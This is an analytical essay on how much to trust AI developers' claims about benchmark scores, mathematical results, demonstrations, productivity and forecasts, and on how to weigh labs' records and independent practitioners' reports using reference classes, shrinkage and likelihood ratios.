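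Copying a rival's score is unfair to the rival if the new model had a better setup. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported 88.7% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, against 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. Chan pointed out that OpenAI had let GPT-4o write out its reasoning first but had used scores without this step for the other models. Without that step, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. Chan thought differences below one point meant little on such a test. OpenAI did disclose the method for its own model in the caption.

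Chan, a model evaluations researcher, concluded that specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct", while headline claims are often misleading. He considered outright fraud rare. The reasons he gave for misleading headlines include picking favourable benchmarks, comparing with an outdated version of a rival, and averaging over differences that matter to users. One of his examples is Google's 2022 announcement of PaLM. PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 65%, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics, and people now generally regard it as more useful.

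Chan gave no count, so his 2024 finding is an expert's summary of cases he knew. Later evidence fits the first half of it fairly well. Leaving out Mistral's scores, Epoch AI and CAIS reran 12 scores that developers had reported, and all 12 came within 5 points in the closest available setup. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, since at that rate 12 successes in a row would happen about once in 20 times. Adding o3 and o3-mini as failures gives 12 out of 14, or 86%, which is probably too low because those two cases became well known because they failed, whereas Epoch AI and CAIS published every comparison they made.

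For headlines, the best available figures are still those from university press releases, and Chan's "often misleading" is compatible with them.

### Mathematical results that anyone can check

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of these problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil deleted the post and that some OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

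Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, had written that the problems were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil turned this true claim into a false one by calling the problems "previously unsolved", and added that they had been open for decades. The underlying ability was still useful. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since that October, mostly by searching the literature.

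Real solutions followed within months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). A few days later Google announced that one of its models had solved nine other Erdős problems, and mathematicians checked those too, according to Durham University.

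A computer can also check a proof if a mathematician or a model writes it in Lean, a programming language that lets a program verify every step. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems by its then-unreleased model Astra, all with Lean certificates, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, again with a Lean proof. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, which is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy a set of conditions with three variables each. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published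 by Anthropic, presents a refutation that Anthropic's model found separately.

Someone who dismissed this announcement because of the Erdős episode a year earlier would have used the wrong reference class. Both were OpenAI claims about famous mathematical problems, but Weil's post offered no new proof to check, while this claim is supported by a Lean certificate and a second lab's independent result. With that evidence, it hardly matters which company made the claim.

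A certificate shows that a theorem is true, but not whether it is new. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's AI system Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. One of them, Problem 397, had already appeared on a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection test.

Terence Tao's public wiki of AI work on the Erdős problems allows a rough estimate of how often results that looked new really were. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports about 60 entries in the wiki where people contributed little and nobody has found comparable literature, and about 25 more where someone later found comparable literature. By that count, about 70% of the results that looked new still do. The true figure may be lower, because more old papers may surface. The entries also vary in quality and come from amateurs and academics as well as labs.

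Google DeepMind got a worse ratio when it screened 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Its system addressed 13 of them, 8 by finding an existing solution and 5 with arguments that seemed new. The team reported the two numbers separately, which Weil had not done.

Announcements of solved problems also leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested models on 68 open problems chosen in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem and formal verification of every solution. Only the newest model solved any, with a success rate of about 3%, and 63 of the 68 problems remain open. A lab whose model performed at that level on all 68 could truthfully announce two solved problems, and a reader who knew only about those two would greatly overestimate the model's chance of solving another. At these rates a solution costs about $10,000, which may still be cheap for an important problem.

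Claims about security flaws can be partly checked in the same way, because a program's maintainers can confirm a reported bug. But most of what Anthropic claimed for Claude Mythos Preview involved flaws it could not yet publish.

### Demonstrations

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a six-minute video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person draw a duck, hide a ball under cups and make hand gestures, and to answer aloud in real time. Google then told Bloomberg that it had made the video by giving the model still images and written prompts. In one scene, Gemini appeared to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures, but Google's blog post on the making of the video shows that the model had received three photographs of the hand positions and a hint that it was looking at a game.

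Gemini's answers were real but shortened, and Google disclosed in the video's description that it had cut the delays. Viewers still came away believing that Gemini could hold a live conversation about what it saw, which the video did not show. By the categories used for Astra, the video was misleading rather than false.

In January 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, said that its agents had worked for about a week to build a web browser. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, described more than three million lines of code and a display engine written from scratch, but admitted that the browser only "kind of" worked. Developers who downloaded the code found that it would not compile and that it relied on existing open-source components for jobs such as reading web pages' code. Cursor repaired the build within days, and outsiders then got the browser to display real web pages, with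 visible faults. The agents had produced a browser, though the achievement was narrower than the announcement suggested.

A demonstration gives little evidence of reliability even when nothing in it is staged. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time and the company films 50 attempts, the chance of at least one good clip is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A model that nearly always succeeds would almost certainly produce one too, so the clip's likelihood ratio is about 1.08, which barely changes the odds that the model is reliable.

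There is no rate for how often demonstrations hold up, because nobody has listed the ones that turned out to be accurate. Google's and Cursor's are known because critics exposed their flaws. Outsiders can check a demonstration only if the company releases more than a video. Cursor published its code, which let outsiders settle the dispute in days, and Google disclosed its prompts in a blog post.

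### Performance on real work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often graders judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

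The lab measured the 41.3% itself, on someone else's benchmark and at a high effort setting, so the record of rerun scores is a reasonable starting point for judging it. Even if the true figure were 10 points lower, it would be more than twelve times the 2.5% from thirteen months earlier, so the older figure is too out of date to justify dismissing a lab's claim about professional work. It also matters to customers that the agent failed to match the professional on almost three projects in five.

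These scores measure what models can do, not how often labs describe models' usefulness accurately. The closest evidence on labs' accuracy comes from claims about programmers' productivity. GitHub's own researchers reported that, in a study of 95 programmers, using its Copilot assistant made writing a small web server 55% faster. Michels and colleagues tracked what broader studies by other researchers found. A peer-reviewed field experiment at three organisations found that programmers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week. A randomised trial by METR found that 16 experienced programmers, working on software they knew well, took 19% longer with AI.

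GitHub's figure was correct for one short exercise, but people went on to quote it as a general truth. The later studies do not refute it, because they used different tools, tasks and measures, and METR's trial tested models from early 2025. Still, they found smaller effects than GitHub did, just as independent drug trials tend to find smaller effects than the seller's. A company that sells a coding assistant will naturally test it on the kind of task it does well.

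### Rates for each kind of claim

The table gives the share of claims that held up. A score held up if an outsider's result came within 5 points of it. The first two rows cover the same published numbers, but the second is the relevant one for a company that will use a model with its own software rather than the lab's. Confidence is a judgement of how far the rate could be from the truth, given how few cases there are and how they were found.

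| Kind of claim | Evidence | Rough rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, rerun in a similar setup | All 12 reruns by Epoch AI and CAIS within 5 points; o3 and o3-mini well outside | 80% to nearly 100% | Medium |
| The same score, in a different setup | 2 of 5 in CAIS's uniform setup; 87 of 181 comparisons by Reuel and colleagues | About half | Low |
| Lead over rivals | 8 of 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample reran the rivals | No rate for AI; 65% to 85% by analogy with drug trials | Low |
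| Headline | Chan's judgement that they are often misleading | No rate for AI; 50% to 80% by analogy with press releases | Low |
| Mathematical result is correct | Lean certificates; checks by outside mathematicians | Nearly 100% with a certificate | High |
| Mathematical result is new | About 60 of 85 entries in Tao's wiki | About 70% | Low |
| Demonstration reflects normal performance | Isolated cases, known because they caused a dispute | No rate | None |
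| Usefulness in real work | Remote Labor Index measures ability, not the accuracy of claims; a few productivity studies | No rate | None |
| Forecast of future capability | No systematic count of labs' own forecasts | No rate | None |

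## How much should a developer's own record count?

The rough rates for each kind of claim pool all the labs. But some labs may report more carefully than others, and an outsider often knows how a few of this lab's earlier claims turned out. Those claims are the closest reference class but usually also the smallest. Statisticians handle this conflict with shrinkage, pulling an estimate based on few cases toward the average of a larger class.

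### Combining a short record with a wider class

Suppose 80% of benchmark scores across all labs hold up when outsiders rerun them. Outsiders have rerun five of one lab's scores, and only two held up. The lab's own rate is 40%, but three failures in five could be bad luck.

One way to combine the two rates is to treat the general rate as ten imaginary earlier claims by this lab, eight of which held up. Adding the five real claims gives 10 out of 15, or 67%. A second lab has 20 successes out of 50, which is also 40%. The same ten imaginary claims bring it to 28 out of 60, or 47%. The general formula is:

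estimate = (m × p + k) / (m + n)

Here p is the rate in the wider class, m is the number of imaginary cases (the weight given to that class), and k is how many of the lab's n claims held up. This is the beta-binomial model, which uses a beta distribution to describe how true rates vary from lab to lab and a binomial distribution to describe the luck in each lab's count. The model's 95% range for the estimate is 42% to 87% for the lab with five claims and 34% to 59% for the lab with fifty.

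The answer depends on the weight:

| Weight of the wider class | Lab with 2 of 5 | Lab with 20 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 51% | 42% |
| 10 cases | 67% | 47% |
| 50 cases | 76% | 60% |

The right weight for the wider class depends on how much labs' true rates differ. A weight of 2 suits rates that typically lie about 23 points from the 80% average, a weight of 10 suits a typical gap of 12 points, and a weight of 50 suits one under 6. If labs are nearly alike, a poor record is mostly bad luck and the wider class should dominate.

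With enough data, an outsider could estimate the weight from how much labs' rates vary. If each lab had 20 checked claims, chance alone would give their observed rates a standard deviation of about 9 points. An observed standard deviation of 15 points would imply a weight of about 10. Nobody has published such counts, and Epoch AI's comparison covered only one model per developer, so for now it is best to try several weights. A buyer who needs 70% confidence would turn down the lab with a record of 20 of 50 at every weight in the table. For the lab with 2 of 5, the decision depends on the weight, so the buyer needs other evidence.

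Shrinkage also removes the need to decide how many cases are enough, which Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics requires. At a weight of 10, the lab's own record makes up a third of the estimate after five claims and five-sixths after fifty.

Fifty claims may contain less information than 50 independent claims would, because labs publish scores in batches. Suppose the claims came from five launches, with ten claims each, and claims from the same launch had a correlation of 0.3 because they shared a test setup. They would be worth about 14 independent claims, or 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), and the estimate for that lab would be 57% instead of 47%.

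### Scoring a record

To score a lab's record, an outsider first lists every checkable claim in a fixed set of documents, such as all the launch posts and system cards of the past two years. The outsider then writes a rule for judging each claim before anyone looks up how it turned out. Claims that nobody has checked stay on the list without a verdict. Test scores, headlines and executives' forecasts go on separate lists, because a lab's engineers may report test results carefully while its chief executive guesses freely about next year.

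A shorter list of the claims people remember can give a very different rate. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions" about AI. By 15 August 2026 it had logged 12 and settled 5, of which 1 was right. The correct forecast came from Yudkowsky, who had bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the company heads Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

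Suppose an executive makes 30 modest forecasts, of which 27 come true, and 10 startling ones, of which two come true. The full record is 29 out of 40, or 73%, but a list of only the startling forecasts gives 20%. Deadlines also bias the record, because the forecasts with the earliest deadlines settle first, while several of the ledger's open forecasts run to 2029 and cannot fail until then. Five cases are also very few, and one success in five is compatible with true success rates from about 4% to 62%.

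The ledger's 20% is therefore a poor guide to AI executives' statements in general. It is somewhat relevant to the next startling forecast, but almost irrelevant to a benchmark score.

Grading a forecast can also change its meaning. In 2016 Hinton said that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" and that people should stop training them. The ledger counted the forecast as correct if AI had reduced the demand for radiologists or their number by about 2021. Their number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so the ledger marked the forecast as missed. That grade fairly judges Hinton's advice about training, but it doesn't settle whether software could read scans better.

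The annual State of AI Report has a more complete record, because it makes about ten forecasts each year and grades all of them a year later. Of the 69 forecasts graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if partial hits count as half. The scoring method matters more for the ten forecasts made in 2025, which included two hits and five partial hits, so the rate is either 20% or 45%. The forecasters grade themselves, but they publish a reason for each verdict, and outsiders can dispute it.

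Most of their misses were about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked the prediction as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

### A forecast that came true late

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. The first forecast was due by 10 September 2025. The second stated only a possibility, so almost no outcome could refute it.

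That autumn Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the first forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether the models now wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said they did on many teams, but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which the safety research group Redwood Research published about seven months after the forecast, disputes even this. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared software, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If all useful code counted, including scripts run only once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

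Anthropic later published official figures. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. A footnote explains that the leadership's public estimates of "90% or more" had included scripts and experimental code. In November, Anthropic stated in the amended prospectus for its public share offering that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

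Whether the forecast was right therefore depends on the rule:

| Rule | By 10 September 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all code everywhere | False | No reliable count |
| 90% of merged code at Anthropic | False; about 50% a month later, by Redwood Research's estimate | True, if "contributions" means merged code |
| 90% of all useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Unclear | True, by the leadership's estimate |
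| 90% on some teams at Anthropic | Probably true | True |

The first rule is the most literal, because Amodei spoke of "the code" in general and mentioned no company. Redwood Research used the second, which is more favorable to him, and still judged the forecast false. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blog Daring Fireball revisited the forecast after exactly a year and accepted that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines by then. But it argued that much of this code was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written, so AI's share had risen without human programmers necessarily writing less.

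Marking the forecast "false" loses useful information. Under the second rule, it came true about a year late. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone who expected little change would have been further from the truth than Amodei. Redwood Research, which criticized the forecast, expected the threshold to be crossed 9 to 15 months after it was made. Anthropic's figures put the crossing at roughly 15 to 18 months, so Redwood was probably a little too optimistic as well.

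A fair record includes both whether the forecast event happened by the deadline and how late it was. Redwood Research read Amodei's words as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months. On that reading, his Brier score for this forecast is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%. A planner could also use the delay to extend Amodei's next deadline. The event took about eighteen months, three times the longest time he forecast, but one case is a weak basis for tripling all his timelines. It is better to start from the usual delay for ambitious technology forecasts and move part of the way toward his.

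Redwood Research also concluded from the episode that Amodei's offhand remarks deserve little weight. It does believe specific, precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, because more people and procedures guard against falsehoods there. There is also reason to check who is speaking and about what. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said AI wrote 100% of his own code. A reader can easily take the headline's 100% for a company-wide figure, but that figure was more than 80% four months later.

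### Reputation and cheap talk

A lab's past record predicts its future honesty only if the lab still has a reason to be honest. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform the receiver if the two sides' interests are similar enough.

Here is their model with a lab in it. A model's true ability lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Only the lab knows it. Readers want their estimate to match the truth, while the lab wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If the lab stated exact numbers, it would always add 10 points and readers would subtract them again, so exact numbers cannot work. The most informative language that survives has two messages:

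1. The lab calls the ability "low" if it is below 30 and "high" if it is above 30.
2. Readers who hear "low" estimate 15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "high" estimate 65.
3. A lab whose model is at 25 would like readers to believe 35. An estimate of 15 is 20 points away from that and one of 65 is 30 points away, so the lab truthfully says "low".
4. A lab at 35 would like readers to believe 45, which is closer to 65, so it says "high".

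If the lab wants readers' estimates to be at least 25 points too high, its messages carry no information. A lab launching a product usually wants readers to think as highly of it as possible, so adjectives they can't check should barely change their estimates.

Firms can become somewhat more honest when they deal with the same customers repeatedly. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) models a firm that announces two products in succession. The firm always wants customers to wait for its product, whether it is good or bad, so a single announcement carries no information. With two announcements, customers remember whether the first was true, so the firm has to weigh the sales it gains from lying now against the trust it loses next time.

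That trust matters most to firms that expect their next product to be good, because customers will soon see its quality for themselves. In the model, firms above a certain level of research ability admit when a product is weak, while less able firms lie. Customers who allow for this still gain from the announcements on average. But no firm's last announcement is credible, because no later sale depends on it.

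The model suggests that an AI lab falling behind its rivals has less reason to protect its reputation, even if it built an excellent record when it was doing better. The model assumes that customers eventually learn the truth, which holds for a poor product but less reliably for an inflated score that nobody tries to reproduce.

The fear of losing trust may also restrain claims about dates less than claims about abilities. *Software Preannouncements and Their Impact on Customers' Perceptions and Vendor Reputation* (Hoxmeier, 2000) surveyed database administrators and found that a supplier's reputation was more closely correlated with delivering the promised functions than with delivering on time. If AI customers are similar, an executive whose forecast comes true a year late loses little trust, so this fear does little to make forecast dates accurate.

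### What silence reveals

A lab that cannot lie about a checkable fact can still keep quiet about it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed why silence often fails to hide the fact. Suppose that every lab has run the same test, that scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely, and that publishing is free. If nobody published, readers would assume a score of 50. Labs with scores above 50 would then gain by publishing, and the average of the silent labs would drop to 25. Those above 25 would publish next, and so on, until only the lab with the worst score had nothing to gain.

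The argument weakens if readers don't know whether the lab ran the test. If there is an even chance that it did, labs with scores above about 41 publish, while lower-scoring labs stay silent, as do those that never ran the test. A silent lab's expected score is then about 41. If 90% of labs run the test, that figure drops to about 24. Silence is therefore a bad sign mainly on standard benchmarks, which every lab has surely run, and for figures that a company must have on file.

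Anthropic's share of AI-written code is an example of the latter. In autumn 2025 its leaders were quoting figures of up to 90%, and Redwood Research was asking for an official number with a definition. As a rough guess, Anthropic had a 70% chance of publishing the AI-written share of merged code if it really was 90%, and a 10% chance if it was lower. Silence then had a 30% chance in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, a likelihood ratio of one to three. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance should have lowered that to 25%. The figure of more than 80% for May 2026 suggests that this reader would have been right to lower it.

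A rival's score missing from a developer's results is weaker evidence, because the developer may not have had that score. OpenAI's table for Astra had no ARC-AGI-3 score for Anthropic's Fable models, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI had one.

### When an old record stops applying

A developer's record reflects the people, incentives and kinds of claim that produced it. When one of these changes, the old cases still count, but for less. A simple method is to count each old case as a fraction of a case. Suppose the lab with 20 successes out of 50 replaces the team that runs its tests, and 7 of the next 10 scores hold up. With a weight of 10 for the wider class, the estimate is 50% if the old claims count in full, 56% if each counts as half a claim, and 75% if none counts. Even if the lab had not improved, a gap this large between the old and new records would arise by chance about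 8 times in 100, so the ten new claims alone do not prove that it has.

A company has more reason to exaggerate just before it sells shares to the public, because a higher valuation is worth more to it then. But American law lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus, and a listed company has to keep reporting its results afterwards. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions. That statement deserves more trust than Amodei's similar remark to Benioff a year earlier, although the company had more to gain from it. In an interview given in the same weeks, the company would have the same motive to exaggerate but none of the legal risk.

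When deciding how much weight to give a lab's record, a change in the kind of claim matters most. A lab with fifty accurate benchmark scores has shown that it can run tests and report them, but that is little evidence for its first claim to have automated research. To judge the new claim, an outsider should return to the wider reference class for such claims and treat the old record as, at most, a few extra cases.

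### When a lab calls its own model dangerous

Labs sometimes warn that their own model could cause serious harm. Such a warning may be an admission against the lab's interest, because it invites regulation, alarms customers and may delay sales. But it may also be advertising, since a model that can break into any computer must be very capable.

The post *Against Credulous AI Hype* takes the second view, suggesting that Anthropic may have described the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the model to build excitement before the company's share offering. One commenter replied that calling a business product extremely dangerous is an odd way to sell it. Another thought that a false claim about security flaws would soon be exposed. A third recalled GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse and released that November.

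The two readings lead to very different estimates. Suppose a lab with a dangerous model announces the danger 80% of the time. If the warning hurts the lab, perhaps only 10% of labs without such a model would make it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If the warning is good publicity, perhaps 60% would, which gives a ratio of 1.3. Starting from a 30% chance that the model is as dangerous as the lab claims, the first ratio raises the estimate to 77% and the second to 36%.

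What a lab gives up helps show which reading is closer. A lab loses revenue by keeping a model off the market, if the model really is ready to sell. It gives up much less by supporting a pause that depends on others. When Anthropic published its essay on AI that builds itself, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company was urging an industrywide pause as it prepared to go public. The essay is more guarded. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and nobody could verify that at the time.

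If such warnings were meant mainly to impress investors, the prospectus would be the place for them. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was playing the danger down and trying to sound like a normal business. That is evidence against the advertising theory, at least for investors. A week later, however, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The warning is consistent with legal caution, since lawyers want a prospectus to list every serious risk, but also with advertising, since Mowshowitz found that AI improving itself was the core of the business plan.

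An admission is better evidence of candour when it doesn't make the model look more powerful. The commenter who doubted the advertising theory pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed accidentally training a model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning that researchers read to see what a model is doing. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this, and it is hard to see how disclosing it could have helped sales.

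## How much should reports from independent practitioners count?

Within days of a model's launch, programmers, researchers and consultants who have tried it publish their own verdicts. They don't sell the model and have used it for real work, so a reader who distrusts the lab's account naturally turns to them. The likelihood ratio of such a report determines how far it should move an estimate.

### Three reports or one

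Suppose a lab claims that its model can prepare a small company's monthly accounts without correction, and a reader puts the odds that this is true at 2 to 1 (67%). An accountant tries the model and reports that it worked. The reader thinks an accountant would report this 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, because a weaker model might also get an easy month right. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, so the odds rise to 4 to 1 (80%).

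If the accountant had reported a failure, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, and the odds would have fallen to 2 to 3 (40%). Criticism moves the estimate further than praise here because even weak models get a fair amount of praise.

If three accountants each test the model on their own books and report success, the odds double three times, to 16 to 1 (94%). This calculation assumes the reports are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one report to help predict the others. If two of the accountants only repeated the first one's post, they would have written the same thing whether or not the model works. Their reports therefore have a ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, where they were after the first report.

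Many real cases fall between these two. If there is an even chance that each later reporter copied the first one instead of running a test, each later report has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, and the three together give odds of 6.6 to 1 (87%). Reports can also be dependent without any copying. If three accountants all used a spreadsheet template from the lab, any advantage the template gave the model would affect all three reports.

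### Witnesses who may be unreliable

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled this problem in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a reliable witness always reports the truth, and an unreliable one says "yes" at some fixed rate whatever the truth is. If r is the chance that the witness is reliable and a is the rate at which an unreliable one says "yes", then a "yes" has this ratio:

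likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

The accountant's figures of 80% and 40% follow if the accountant has a 40% chance of being reliable and unreliable accountants praise two models in three. If unreliable accountants praised every model, the ratio between the two figures would fall from 2 to 1.7. If they praised only one in ten, it would rise to 7.7. So praise from a habitual critic is much stronger evidence than praise from an enthusiast, even if both are equally likely to have tested the model properly.

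A report also changes how much the reader should trust the reporter. In this model, trust rises after a "yes" if the claim was more probable than a, and falls if it was less probable. Suppose the reader had given the lab's claim a 20% chance. The accountant's praise raises that to 33%, but it also lowers the chance that the accountant is reliable from 40% to 17%, because people who praise carelessly are more likely than reliable people to endorse an improbable claim.

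This is reasonable if the 20% was reasonable. But if the claim is true and the reader was out of date, the reader has lowered their trust in an accurate accountant, whose next favourable report will have a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2. *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) studied the effects of such misjudgements by simulating otherwise ideal reasoners who judged their sources either by how events turned out or by how well each report fitted what they already expected. For AI, judging by outcomes means checking what a reviewer wrote about earlier models against what people later learned about them.

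Bovens and Hartmann also found an exception to the rule that reports from two witnesses are stronger evidence than two reports from one. With the accountant's figures, favourable reports from two accountants have a combined ratio of 4, while two from the same accountant have a ratio of only 2.5, because that accountant may be unreliable both times. Suppose instead that the chance of being reliable is only 20% and that unreliable accountants praise one model in five. Two favourable reports from one accountant then have a ratio of 7.3, against 5.1 for one each from two accountants. An unreliable accountant would seldom praise the same model twice, so the second report is good evidence that the accountant is reliable. Each report has to come from a fresh test, since posting the same result twice adds nothing.

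### Developers who thought they were faster

The model assumes that a reliable witness knows the truth. Practitioners usually know whether a program ran or a sum came out right, but they may be poor judges of how much time a tool saved them. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI. METR also asked them how much time they thought they had saved.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they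 could choose any tool, or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

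The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). But they misjudged the effect of the tool, and they hardly changed their minds after months of using it.

Critics raised several objections to the finding of a slowdown. Sixteen people is a small sample, and a confidence interval that starts at 2% barely excludes no effect. The developers knew their code extremely well, so AI had less to add, and Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on the tasks that developers knew best. Only 44% had used Cursor before, though those who had were slowed about as much as the rest. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, including flaws in their own design. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way on the other ten.

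One of the 16 raised another objection in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. This developer had kept important or daunting tasks out of the study to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and had also left out large open-ended tasks, where AI might have helped more. The developer thought citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

These are good reasons not to assume that AI slows programmers down in general, but they do much less to explain why the developers misjudged the tasks they did submit. Even if AI added only 2% to their time, the favourable end of the interval, their estimate of a 20% saving was off by 22 points.

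People may write "it makes me much faster" whether or not it is true. Suppose 90% of users who are faster would say so, and 75% of those who aren't. A report would then multiply the odds that the user is faster by 1.2, which moves odds of 2 to 1 (67%) only to 2.4 to 1 (71%).

### The 2026 follow-up

A trial of early-2025 tools is a poor guide to late-2026 ones. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

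METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor high values, compared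 with 6% overall.

Social media users were less careful. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts announcing that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Ten such posts would all have rested on one figure from ten developers, which METR itself had warned readers not to trust, though someone who read them all might have felt that evidence was piling up.

### What self-reports leave out

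METR (2026) also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders in early 2026. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast at tasks but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may take an hour instead of a week to build a dashboard that the project hardly needed. A practitioner can therefore be right about working three times as fast while the employer gains much less.

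METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been about their own gains. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value in answer to two questions. Two of them had public output that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was hardly typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

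Practitioners also see only their own part of the work. Michels and colleagues report that, by May 2026, usage data from 22,000 developers showed lasting individual gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. A developer may therefore accurately report finishing more code while the team is no better off.

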